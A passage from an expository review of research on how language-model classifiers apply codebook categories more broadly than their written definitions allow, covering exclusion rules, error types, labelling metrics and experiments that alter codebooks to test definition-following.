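# When language-model classifiers apply a category more broadly than its written definition allows

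## Written categories, exclusion rules and how over-labelling is measured

Text classification means sorting documents into named categories. Social scientists use it to turn speeches and news reports into data, and online platforms use it to find posts that break their rules. Large language models now do much of this work. The user typically gives the model a written definition of each category, often with a list of things that do not count, and asks it to label each text. Sometimes the model puts a text into a category that the definition rules out, usually because the text sounds like it belongs there.

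In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, a sentence from a South African party manifesto and the full list of categories with their definitions. The sentence promised more financial support for university students, especially those from poor families, and human coders had labelled it "education positive". The model returned "welfare positive", even though the entry for that category includes the sentence "This category excludes education." It added in brackets that "education positive" might apply instead, depending on the manifesto's focus.

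A codebook is a document that defines each category and tells coders, human or machine, how to apply it. The sentence about education is an exclusion criterion, a written rule that keeps a certain kind of text out of a category even if the text resembles it. The manifesto sentence is a near miss because money for poor students sounds like welfare but falls outside the category's definition. Labelling it "welfare positive" is over-inference, which means assigning a category to a text that the written definition does not cover. The human coders' answer is the gold label, the standard against which researchers score the model.

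Halterman and Keith chose this case to illustrate a kind of error, so it cannot show how common the error is. It is also a slightly messy example, because the prompt asked for one label and the model gave two. In their manual review, they classed the output as non-compliance with the prompt, but their scoring program takes the first valid label it finds, which here is "welfare positive".

### From codebook to prompt, and from output to label

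Halterman and Keith rewrote each codebook entry in a fixed format so that both people and machines could read it. The table shows the entry for "riot" from BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan.

| Part of the entry | Purpose | Content for "riot", paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The exact string to return | RIOT |
| Definition | The core meaning, usually in one sentence | A violent clash between sizeable groups, or one informal crowd that turns violent |
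| Clarification | Further conditions for belonging | Neither group can be a state force, with an exception for a series of clashes around one event |
| Negative clarification | What does not belong | Students against the police: a violent political demonstration |
| Positive example | A text that fits | Members of one student federation wounded in a clash with a rival federation |
| Negative example | A text that does not fit | A mob beats police officers who had raided a gambling den |

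The finished prompt opens with a general instruction, lists all the entries, gives the document, and ends with a reminder to return one label and nothing else. It can get long because the entries can be much longer than the document. The manifesto codebook, for example, has 142 categories and runs to 3,910 words, while the typical text to be labelled has 16. The rule about education and welfare takes up four words of that codebook.

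Many exclusion criteria refer to a neighbouring category, as the riot entry does. A prompt that describes only one category and asks for a yes or no may therefore omit the category where the excluded text belongs. Halterman and Keith give the example of a drone strike, which a model could reasonably label an assassination unless the prompt also includes the codebook's separate category for assassination by drone. In preliminary runs, they found that asking about one category at a time did not improve accuracy.

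Halterman and Keith let the model write freely, then search its output for the first string that matches a valid label. This matching can produce the wrong label. On one news story, the model wrote "counter protest" and the program recorded "protest".

Other systems skip the writing. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe two ways to do this. An ordinary language model can score each option by how probable the option's name is as a continuation of the prompt. For an option $o_i$ made of $|o_i|$ tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes), the score is

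$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log P(o_i \mid \text{prompt})$$

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long names from scoring lower just because they are long. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the option with the highest probability. The alternative is a typed decision model, which vendors began selling in 2026. In the open versions that Azizi and colleagues studied, the software inserts a marker into the input for each option, the model computes a number at each marker, and the same normalization turns those numbers into probabilities. A user who has probabilities, rather than only a written answer, can set a cut-off for a yes/no category. Raising the cut-off will usually remove some wrong labels but miss more true cases.

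### One word, several fixed meanings

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) uses a distinction from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to explain why it is not enough to ask a model whether a text is about a protest. A background concept is the loose, everyday meaning of a category name. A systematized concept is the specific meaning a codebook gives it, which differs between codebooks.

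They compared the definitions of "protest" used by ACE, ACLED, CAMEO and CCC. ACE is a programme for extracting events from text, and ACLED is a hand-coded dataset on conflict and protest. CAMEO is a coding scheme behind several machine-coded datasets, and CCC is the Crowd Counting Consortium's record of protests in the United States.

| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
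| One person alone | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs at least three | Implicitly yes | Yes, no size limit |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes, riots count | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Gathering in favour of a policy | Not mentioned | No | No, coded as cooperation | Coded as "rally" |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | No, unless a demonstration goes with it | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |

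The definitions also differ in length, from around 40 words in ACLED to more than 700 in CAMEO. ACLED's rule against violent protesters excludes the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses", while a codebook that counts riots may include it. Halterman and Keith stress that neither answer is more accurate. A researcher needs to exclude riots to study whether peaceful protest changes how people vote, but not to count all unrest.

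A prompt can specify a category more or less precisely, by giving only its name ("Is this a protest?"), a general dictionary definition, or what Halterman and Keith call a stipulative definition, which is written for one purpose and includes its own exclusions. A language model will return a plausible label in all three cases. Human coders ask during pilot rounds whether strikes count and how many people make a protest, so the researcher has to write the answers down. Without these questions, Halterman and Keith argue, researchers using a model are tempted to skip this step. They point to a well-known comparison across 25 social-science benchmarks whose prompts mostly left out the class definitions.

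### Missing rules and misapplied rules

A wrong label can come from a conceptualization error, in which the codebook is incomplete because the rule that would have settled the case was never written or never reached the coder. It can also come from an operationalization error, in which the coder misapplied an existing rule. The term "operationalization error" comes from Halterman and Keith's 2025 preprint of *What is a protest anyway?*. The published version calls it a "scoring error" because different fields use "operationalization" for different steps.

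The test for telling them apart is whether a perfect expert who had only the written codebook could have made the same mistake. For example, a model might label a riot as a protest when the researcher wanted riots left out. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, the expert could have done the same, and the codebook is at fault. If the codebook excludes violent events, the expert would have got it right, and the model is at fault. Only this second kind, an operationalization error, is a failure to follow instructions. The manifesto case is an operationalization error because the prompt excluded education.

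The thought experiment assumes that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label. Halterman and Keith admit that this leaves out subjective tasks and truly ambiguous documents, and that no codebook foresees every edge case. As a working standard, they expect a codebook to cover whatever experts in the field agree is relevant.

Halterman and Keith also ran a simulation to show that a better model cannot make up for a missing rule. Each run had 10,000 simulated records, in which peaceful protests and violent events had opposite effects on an outcome. One version of the codebook excluded violent events from the protest category, while the other did not mention them, so anyone who followed it faithfully marked every violent event as a protest. Their settings imply that, with no labelling errors, about 14.4% of the records are protests under the complete codebook and 19.4% under the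 incomplete one. As they lowered the simulated model's error rate from 20% to zero, the estimated effect of protest under the incomplete codebook stayed biased at every error rate, even after a statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels.

The best evidence on how often missing rules are to blame in practice comes from *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial typed decision model. They used Jev zero-shot, meaning without labelled examples or extra training, and based its instructions on each paper's own definitions. Jev scored below the original method on 34 of 46 test sets, and they named one main cause for each of the 34. The most common, on 18 test sets, was an annotation convention that the label's name does not reveal. Very large sets of labels accounted for 4,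 overly coarse probabilities for 1, and other or unclear causes for 11. Most of the original methods had been trained on the paper's labelled data, so they could learn unwritten conventions from examples, while Jev had only instructions based on the written definitions.

Their main example is one of under-labelling. In a dataset of implicit hate speech, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the poster's own group. Jev did not have this convention and took the name literally, so it gave the label to only 85 posts, against 150 in the gold labels. If the annotators' private rule had been narrower than the everyday meaning, the same omission would have produced too many labels, which would have looked like over-inference to anyone who didn't know the rule.

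Missing conventions look like a real cause of poor scores, but probably a smaller one than the count of 18 suggests. A language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, changing 7 of the 34. The researchers chose the 24 papers by hand, 15 of them as likely hard cases. The category is also wider than a pure conceptualization error, so some of the 18 may be rules that the model had and misapplied. For example, one test set asks for the order in time of two events in a news story. Its prompt included the annotators' rule for when to answer "vague", but Jev still did badly on that label. When Šuppa and Kopčan added sentences stating the conventions to the prompts, scores rose by only 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), compared with 14.4 points for fully optimized questions.

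### Measuring over-labelling

Suppose a model has to find the members of one category in 10,000 texts. The texts include 500 true members and 600 near misses, which the codebook excludes. The model finds 450 of the true members but also labels 240 of the near misses as members. It makes no other errors.

| | Texts | Labelled | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Near misses | 600 | 240 | 360 |
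| All other texts | 8,900 | 0 | 8,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 | 9,310 |

The usual measures give very different impressions of this one result.

| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions by all texts (9,710 / 10,000) | 97.1% |
| Recall | True cases found by all true cases (450 / 500) | 90% |
| Precision | Correct positive labels by all positive labels (450 / 690) | 65.2% |
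| False discovery rate | Wrong positive labels by all positive labels (240 / 690) | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | Wrong positive labels by all texts outside the category (240 / 9,500) | 2.5% |
| Near misses labelled | Wrongly labelled near misses by all near misses (240 / 600) | 40% |
| Measured prevalence | All positive labels by all texts (690 / 10,000) | 6.9%, true value 5% |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.76.

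Accuracy is the least informative measure here. A program that never assigned the label would score 95%, because 9,500 of the texts are outside the category. About 35% of the model's positive labels are wrong, and a researcher who counted all the positive labels would overestimate the category's frequency by 38%.

Papers often report the false discovery rate under the name "false positive rate". The false discovery rate divides the 240 wrong labels by the number of positive labels the model gave, while the false positive rate divides them by the number of texts that do not belong in the category. In this example, the false discovery rate is nearly 14 times as large. A reported "false positive rate" of 35% therefore can't be compared with other figures until the reader knows which denominator was used.

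Both rates also depend on how many near misses the collection contains. If only 60 of the texts were near misses, the same model would wrongly label 24 of them, and its false discovery rate would drop from 34.8% to 5.1%. If a deliberately hard benchmark contained only the 500 members and the 600 near misses, the model's false positive rate would be 40% and its accuracy 73.6%. The model labels 40% of near misses in every case. This share is therefore the most direct measure of whether a model applies an exclusion criterion, but to compute it, someone must first mark which texts are near misses.

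Prevalence can also mislead, because missed cases and false labels cancel out. If the model had found only 260 of the true cases and still mislabelled 240 near misses, it would have assigned 500 labels, and measured prevalence would be correct even though 48% of the labels were wrong.

Over-labelling and under-labelling can occur in the same set of results. On 1,732 manifesto sentences, Halterman and Keith report a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.36 for Mistral-7B on "welfare positive". There were 136 true cases, so the model must have used the label about 163 times and been wrong in about 114 of them. For a category on government efficiency, with 39 true cases, precision was 0.08 and recall 0.72, which implies roughly 350 labels. On market regulation, the model found none of the 54 true cases. Mistral-7B is weak by today's standards and these numbers are no guide to how current models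 perform, but the same calculation can be used for any model. Precision and recall don't show how many of the 114 wrong welfare labels went to sentences about education, so they can't be used to measure how often the model broke the rule excluding those sentences.

All of these measures compare a model's labels with gold labels, which can be wrong. When Halterman and Keith reread 62 of the manifesto sentences, they disagreed with the human coders on 8%. A model can also get the right answer without using the definition. Mistral-7B correctly chose "peace" for a sentence about "peaceful negotiations", where matching the word would have been enough. Definition adherence (how far a model's labels follow the definition it received) is therefore separate from accuracy and needs a different kind of test. Halterman and Keith, for example, change the codebook and check whether the labels change with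 it.

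## Experiments that alter the codebook to see what the model follows

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses a news sentence about an Algerian activist who staged a hunger strike in prison against abuses by the security forces. The codebook, PLOVER, sorts what one political actor does to another into 15 categories, and the gold label for this sentence is PROTEST. A model could choose this label by applying PLOVER's rule for completed protest actions. It could also choose it because hunger strikes and the word "protest" often occur together, or because a similar example in the prompt had that label. All three routes produce the same output and therefore the same accuracy score.

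One way to separate these routes is to change the text so that they lead to different labels. If the activist only announces the strike, the PLOVER label is THREATEN, and if the activist ends it after negotiations, the label is YIELD. A model that goes by topic would label all three versions PROTEST. Changing the codebook and keeping the text the same tests more directly whether the model follows the definition.

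### The elephant test

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests of this general kind and tried them on open models available in 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method is still useful, but the results are out of date because those models are far behind current ones.

Some simple tests check whether the model can match a definition, copied word for word from the codebook, to its label, and whether it can label the codebook's own examples. Three of the four models did well on these, and Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B. The remaining models could therefore find the relevant passage in a long prompt, which matters for interpreting their later failures.

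The exclusion test adds an arbitrary rule to a category's codebook entry. Halterman and Keith used the sentence "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", marked as an important note. They also made a second version of each document by adding "And we also support elephants". Of the four combinations of codebook and document, the model should withhold the category only in the one that has both the rule and the added sentence.

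| | Codebook unchanged | Codebook with the elephant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text unchanged | Category applies | Category applies |
| Text with the elephant sentence | Category applies | Category does not apply |

The model passes on a document only if it is right in all four cells. A model that ignores the rule gets three cells right, and so does one that drops the category whenever the warning is present, whether or not an elephant appears. Averaging over the cells would give both models 75%, but requiring all four gives them zero.

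Halterman and Keith ran the test with Mistral-7B and Llama-8B on BFRS, the dataset on political violence in Pakistan. They write that both models performed poorly, but they show the scores only as bars in a chart, without numbers. Part of that failure is ordinary misclassification, because a model that mislabels the unaltered document has already failed. With the full codebook, Mistral-7B reached a weighted F1 (an average over categories, weighted by their size) of only 0.53 on this dataset. The chart includes a baseline for unaltered documents, and the gap between that baseline and the test score is the better measure of how badly the models handled the rule.

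Two further tests changed how the category names were used. In the generic-label test, Halterman and Keith replaced each name with a placeholder such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions. In the swapped-label test, they kept the real names but attached each one to another category's definition. A coder who works only from definitions would score the same with either change. The two models scored lower on both tests, and the results again appear in a chart without printed numbers.

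### Removing parts of the codebook, and training on it

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the BFRS codebook and measured Mistral-7B's score each time.

| What the prompt contained | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Full codebook | 0.53 |
| Everything except the closing reminder to return one label | 0.42 |
| Label names and one-sentence definitions only | 0.20 |
| Label names only | 0.29 |

The last two rows are surprising because the model did better with no definitions than with short ones. Halterman and Keith take this as a sign that the model may not have been following the definitions fully. I would put limited weight on this result, since it comes from one model on one dataset. The second row shows that removing the closing reminder lowered F1 by 0.11, even though the reminder doesn't mention any category, so F1 in these runs partly reflects whether the model answered in the expected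 format.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples, raised the F1 scores. Halterman and Keith trained on prompts that contained the codebook, a document and its correct label. After about seven hours of training on 20,978 BFRS examples, using one graphics card, Mistral-7B went from 0.53 to 0.82. Llama-8B went from 0.57 to 0.81. On the manifesto sentences Mistral-7B rose from 0.15 to 0.38, and on CCC, the collection of US protest reports, both models gained 0.07. F1 can't show whether the trained models had become better at reading the codebook or had simply learned how the human coders label such texts. Other researchers later ran experiments on this question.

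### A better codebook and less stable answers than expected

He and colleagues asked whether a clearer codebook gives better labels, and whether better labels mean the model is following the codebook. They tested Gemma2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,033 examples, each a news text with a marked source and target. Each model had to name what the source did to the target.

The experiment compared three prompts. One listed only the label names. A compact codebook added short definitions and grouped the labels into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. An enriched codebook added worked examples, rules for promised or halted actions, and notes on commonly confused categories. One note assigns sending peacekeepers to help to AID, even though sending forces sounds like MOBILIZE. This is close to an exclusion criterion that over-inference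 would break.

| Prompt | Mean macro-F1, 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.457 |
| Compact codebook | 0.574 |
| Enriched codebook | 0.633 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. All four models improved at each step, though for Qwen2.5 the second gain was barely distinguishable from zero. The codebook helped most with fine distinctions. When He and colleagues scored only whether the models distinguished cooperation from conflict, the mean rose from 0.893 to 0.914, because the category names alone were nearly enough to tell the two apart.

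They then reran 312 of the examples with the enriched codebook's entries in reverse order. The names and definitions stayed the same, so the predictions should have too, but an average of 21.2% changed. With the compact codebook, 25.5% changed. The models ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs is not an obvious explanation.

Accuracy barely changed, moving from 0.619 to 0.625. For an average model, the reversal changed about 66 of the 312 answers but produced only about two more correct ones. A researcher who checked only accuracy would see almost no difference between the two prompts, but would get a different dataset from each. The test shows that the answers are unstable, but He and colleagues do not report whether the changes made any category broader or narrower.

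The renaming tests gave mixed results. With placeholder names, the enriched codebook scored a weighted F1 of 0.519 and the compact one 0.566, while a prompt with labelled examples but no full definitions scored only 0.152. The models therefore made considerable use of the definitions when the names were uninformative. With swapped names, the scores fell to 0.081 for the enriched codebook and 0.105 for the compact one. In one case, the swapped codebook gave the name AID to the definition of a threat, so the correct answer for a sentence about North Korea threatening to shell a Christmas tree was AID, but the model answered THREATEN. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the swapped score only to 0.152.

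He and colleagues acknowledge that they renamed each entry's label but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt, which considerably weakens the swapped result. The opening instruction still gave PROTEST as the label for a "protest to request", even though the definition of protest was now labeled MOBILIZE. Some definitions still referred to other categories by their old names, and the sample outputs at the end were unchanged. A model that answered PROTEST might have been relying on the word's ordinary meaning or following the unchanged opening instruction. He and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also give no uncertainty estimates for these tests and no comparison with human coders.

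### Reassigning every definition

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a fuller version of the swap on Halterman and Keith's three datasets. Suppose the codebook has $J$ categories, each with a label $\ell_j$ and a definition $d_j$. The altered codebook is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\pi} = \{(\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j) : j = 1, \dots, J\}, \qquad \pi(j) \neq j \text{ for every } j$$

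Every definition moves to a different label, along with its clarifications and examples. If human coders put a text in category $j$, a model that follows the altered codebook should answer $\ell_{\pi(j)}$, while one that keeps the original mapping will answer $\ell_j$. Mishra and colleagues count these two outcomes separately, along with other valid labels and unusable answers. This improves on a single F1 score, which shows that a model failed to follow the swap but not what it did instead.

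They ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 documents per dataset, with ten different rearrangements.

| Dataset | Labels offered | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label | Other valid label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (US protest events) | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| BFRS (political violence in Pakistan) | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto sentences | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

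The model followed the original mapping more often than the definition on all three. It followed the definition at rates close to those expected from blind guessing, which are 12.5% (one in eight), 8.3% (one in twelve) and 2% (one in 49).

Some of Mistral-7B's 55.80% agreement on protest events may come from falling back on a common, familiar answer. Halterman and Keith report that 647 of the 1,009 development documents in this dataset carry the label "protest", so a program that always answered "protest" would have kept the original label in about 64% of cases. Such answers would not follow the definition, but they would not necessarily show careful use of the label names either.

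On BFRS, nearly two thirds of the model's answers matched neither mapping, so the usual summary, that the model preferred the old mapping, leaves out most of the result. The same model had an F1 of about 0.44 on this dataset when given label names without definitions. If it had ignored the reassigned definitions, it should have kept the original label far more often than 21% of the time, although the comparison is rough because F1 and percentage agreement are different measures. The definitions evidently had an effect, but they mostly disrupted the model's answers without shifting them to the reassigned labels.

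### What training and examples change

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the human labels for each dataset and repeated the test. F1 under the original codebook improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the original labels under the rearranged codebooks also rose in all six, by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points. The largest rise was for Mistral-7B on BFRS, the combination for which Halterman and Keith had found their largest gain from fine-tuning.

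Fine-tuning barely changed how well the models followed the reassigned definitions. Scores fell for both models on protest events, by 3.92 and 2.97 points. Of the other four combinations of model and dataset, three showed no reliable change, and only Llama on the manifesto sentences improved, by 1.96 points. This is roughly what one should expect after training on thousands of texts labelled under the original definitions. A large gain in F1 after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model follows the codebook more closely. If a research team revises an exclusion rule after training, the model may keep applying the old one.

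Examples in the prompt helped much more than definitions. Mishra and colleagues used a search program to find the labelled training texts most similar to each document and added them to the prompt. On BFRS, this raised Mistral-7B's test F1 from 0.548 to 0.774. A plain vote among the labels of the retrieved texts, with no language model, achieved 93% of that gain. On the manifesto sentences, it achieved 75% of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels on similar texts and did not require reading the codebook.

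The researchers swapped one pair of labels in each dataset, such as assassination and terrorism in BFRS, to test whether the model follows the definitions or the examples when they conflict. They swapped the labels in the definitions, in the examples, or in both, and kept the retrieved texts the same. The table gives Mistral-7B's F1 when the swapped labels count as correct.

| Dataset | Definitions exchanged, examples not | Both exchanged |
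|---|---|---|
| Manifesto sentences | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| CCC | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| BFRS | 0.370 | 0.739 |

When every label was reassigned instead of just two, Mistral-7B scored between 0.021 and 0.025 if only the definitions reflected the change, and between 0.485 and 0.704 if the examples did too. The model could follow a strange codebook fairly well after seeing it applied to similar texts, though it had seemed unable to when given only the new definitions.

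Examples also had more influence than definitions when the conflict was reversed. With the original codebook and original examples, Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS was 0.774. Swapping the two labels in the examples alone reduced it to 0.455, even though the correct definitions were in the prompt. Without any codebook it was 0.407, so the definitions recovered only a small part of the loss. A team that narrows a definition but keeps using its old examples therefore risks having the model apply the old, broader category.

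### Evidence that models do respond to definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models generally give priority to the explicit definitions in the prompt. They tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on four tasks: logical relations between sentences (e-SNLI), aspects of well-being in mental-health posts (WellXplain), hate speech (HateXplain), and whether evidence supports a claim (WiCE). They tried every possible assignment of definitions to labels and compared the score for the correct assignment with the average score for the wrong ones. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance.

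| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.13 → 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

These drops can be read in opposite ways depending on how Mohammadi and colleagues scored the wrong assignments, which the paper does not state. They may have kept the original gold labels or moved them along with the definitions.

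Take the three labels of e-SNLI, with equal numbers of texts, and an ideal model that classifies perfectly and always follows the definition it receives. There are five wrong assignments. Three of them exchange two labels and leave the third in place. Scored against the original gold labels, the ideal model is right a third of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0. The other two move all three labels, so the model is never right and the coefficient is −0.5. The average is

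$$\frac{3 \times 0 + 2 \times (-0.5)}{5} = -0.2$$

GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74, and the meaning of that drop depends on whether the gold labels were changed to match the altered definitions. If they were not, a model that followed the definitions would have scored −0.2, so GPT-4 almost always kept the ordinary meaning of the labels. If they were, such a model would have lost nothing, and the drop would mean that GPT-4 mostly followed the definitions.

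Mohammadi and colleagues treat the lower scores as evidence that models rely on definitions. That inference holds only if the gold labels were left unchanged, and in that case the small drops on e-SNLI are evidence against such reliance. Their abstract is closer to this second reading, since they conclude there that models often default to internal representations, particularly in general tasks. I don't think the paper shows that models generally give definitions priority, although it includes individual cases where they do. In one e-SNLI example, Llama-3 chose whichever label carried the definition of "neutral" under all six assignments of definitions to labels.

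A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to over-inference because it changed what the definitions meant. "Entailment" normally means that one sentence must be true if another is. In a slightly incorrect version, the first sentence only had to be possible if the second was true. Anyone who followed this wording would label many more pairs as entailment. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both the correct and the slightly incorrect definitions, so the broader wording had no visible effect on its overall score. When the definitions were plainly contradictory, GPT-4 declined to answer. Llama-3 answered, and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.08.

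### Broader and narrower definitions of toxicity

The clearest evidence that definitions affect labels comes from a study at the California Institute of Technology. In a summary for general readers, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". A gaming platform might count that as toxic, but a hate-speech policy would not, because the insult doesn't target a protected group.

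*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five datasets of toxic or hateful text, giving each model 1,000 texts from each dataset. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Each dataset has its own definition of what counts as toxic or hateful. Casanova and colleagues gave the models that definition, no definition, or one of six others, mostly from other datasets, and asked for a yes or no answer with a confidence from 0 to 100.

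The table gives bias in percentage points, with plus for labelling too many texts and minus for labelling too few. Casanova and colleagues treat the dataset's own definition as the reference.

| Definition in the prompt | Bias | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Reference | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| Toxicity (GameTox) | +0.5 | 86.5% |
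| Offensive language (OLID) | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| General toxicity | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The two hate-speech definitions, which require an attack on a group identity, produced fewer positive labels. The broadest definition, which covers any disruptive behaviour, produced the most. The highest and lowest rates differ by about 25 points, so the wording of the definition certainly affected these models' labels.

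Confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0% with no definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with every definition, right or wrong for the dataset. Casanova and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the model should know that a definition is wrong. The number seems to measure how sure the model is given its instructions, and it doesn't measure whether those instructions match what the researcher intended. A team that sends only low-confidence labels to human reviewers would not notice that its prompt contained the wrong definition.

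Individual errors were harder to change than the overall rate. Casanova and colleagues took the texts that a model had labelled wrongly with no definition and checked how it labelled them when the prompt added definitions, examples or both. The changed prompts corrected only 34.8% of those errors. In a yes/no task any change to a wrong answer corrects it, so about two thirds of the wrong answers stayed the same. The correction rate was 51.8% when the model had been 60% to 70% confident, and 20.8% when it had been more than 90% confident. If models are also highly confident about near misses that strongly resemble a category, which this study didn't test, those errors would be among the hardest to fix with a better definition.

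Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how closely the explanation matched the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on that dataset, with a partial correlation of 0.41 across 54 model-dataset pairs. This fits the idea that models bring their own background concept to the task, but nobody manipulated that concept to test whether accuracy would change.

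### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. In the toxicity study, the definition never contradicted the label outright. "Toxic" can reasonably mean identity-based hate or any rude behaviour, so the definition only had to move the category's boundary. In a swap, the model has to call a threat AID, which contradicts the ordinary meaning of the word. A model could easily adjust a boundary but fail to override a word's ordinary meaning. The placeholder results from He and colleagues fit this account, since definitions worked reasonably well when the category had no familiar name.

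The studies also measure different things. Casanova and colleagues show that a narrower definition lowered the number of positive labels. Their texts have gold labels for each dataset's own definition but none for the substituted ones, so they can't show that the models dropped the label from the right texts. A model that became less likely to label any text positive after reading a strict definition would produce the same fall. Mishra and colleagues score each text against the altered codebook, which is a much harder standard.

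The effect also depends somewhat on the task. Mohammadi and colleagues found that wrong definitions reduced GPT-4's score by about a tenth on e-SNLI and by about half on the well-being posts. The number of categories seems less important. He and colleagues ran a version of their test with only two labels, cooperation and conflict. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 with placeholder names and full definitions, but they still did badly when the two names were swapped. With two labels, a wrong answer is almost always the other label, so a low score means that the models mostly kept the original names. The caveat about leftover names in the prompt applies to this result too.

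Model size explains little of the difference in results within the range tested. Mishra and colleagues repeated their test on four models, using 200 documents and one rearrangement. Llama-3.3-70B kept the original label more often than it followed the definition on all three datasets: 57.0% against 24.5% on protest events, 45.0% against 24.5% on BFRS, and 49.5% against 0% on the manifesto sentences. The smaller Llama-3-8B followed the definitions slightly more often on two of the three. In the toxicity study, Mistral-Small-24B corrected 44.2% of its errors under changed prompts, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 corrected 27.8%.

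The newest model in any of these studies dates from 2025, and He and colleagues tested models only up to 9 billion parameters. Current models are generally much better at following long and unusual instructions, and I expect the elephant test to be easy for them. These results cannot show whether current models also do better with swapped names or with a boundary that has moved only slightly.

### From artificial rules to real ones

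Real exclusion criteria differ from all of these manipulations. The elephant rule is easier to apply in one respect, because it only requires spotting a word. A rule that excludes violent events from "protest" requires a judgment about what happened, often from a text that never uses the word "violent". But the elephant rule is also harder in another respect, because an elephant has no bearing on whether an event is a bombing. Real exclusions usually make sense, and the codebook often names the neighbouring category where the text belongs.

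Swapping has a more basic limitation, which Mishra and colleagues acknowledge. It exchanges the categories' names but leaves their boundaries unchanged. A model could fail the test completely by keeping the original names, yet still respect every exclusion criterion in the original codebook. Another could correctly label threats as AID, as the swapped codebook requires, and still apply that label to near misses. Human coders might also do badly on the swap or ask whether the codebook contained a mistake, and GPT-4's refusal to answer under contradictory definitions may be reasonable. A low swap score therefore can't be converted into a rate of over-inference.

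A closer test would keep Halterman and Keith's four-way design but replace the elephant with a rule that researchers use, such as ACLED's exclusion of violent protesters. The experimenter would take reports of peaceful and violent demonstrations, present each with and without that rule, and count how often the label changes only for the violent ones. None of the experiments here does this. Halterman and Keith's ablation never removed the exclusion criteria on their own, so its scores can't show how much those rules affected the labels.

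## Human audits of the labels models assigned

Changing a codebook can show whether a model follows a definition, but someone has to reread the labelled texts to find out how many labels in a real dataset are wrong. In a typical audit, a person samples the texts a model put in a category and checks each one against the written definition. The share found wrong is the false discovery rate. Every percentage of wrong labels in this section is a false discovery rate, even where the paper calls it a "false positive rate".

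### GPT-4o and the Apache emails

The Apache Software Foundation hosts open-source software projects. New projects go through a probationary period, after which senior members discuss by email whether each one has succeeded. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons members give in these discussions. They drew up six categories, or codes, from 16 interviews with members. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled 3,149 emails, with a separate prompt for each code, and gave a short rationale for each decision.

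Dunivin and colleagues had tightened the codebook's definitions for the model and added boundary rules and negative examples. The code Mentor Engagement, for example, covers how active and helpful a project's mentors are. Its entry excludes emails that mention a mentor's opinion without describing the quality of the mentoring, and emails in which a mentor appears only as the organizer of a vote. Technical and Market covers a project's technical significance and its appeal to users, but an email that only describes what the software is for does not qualify.

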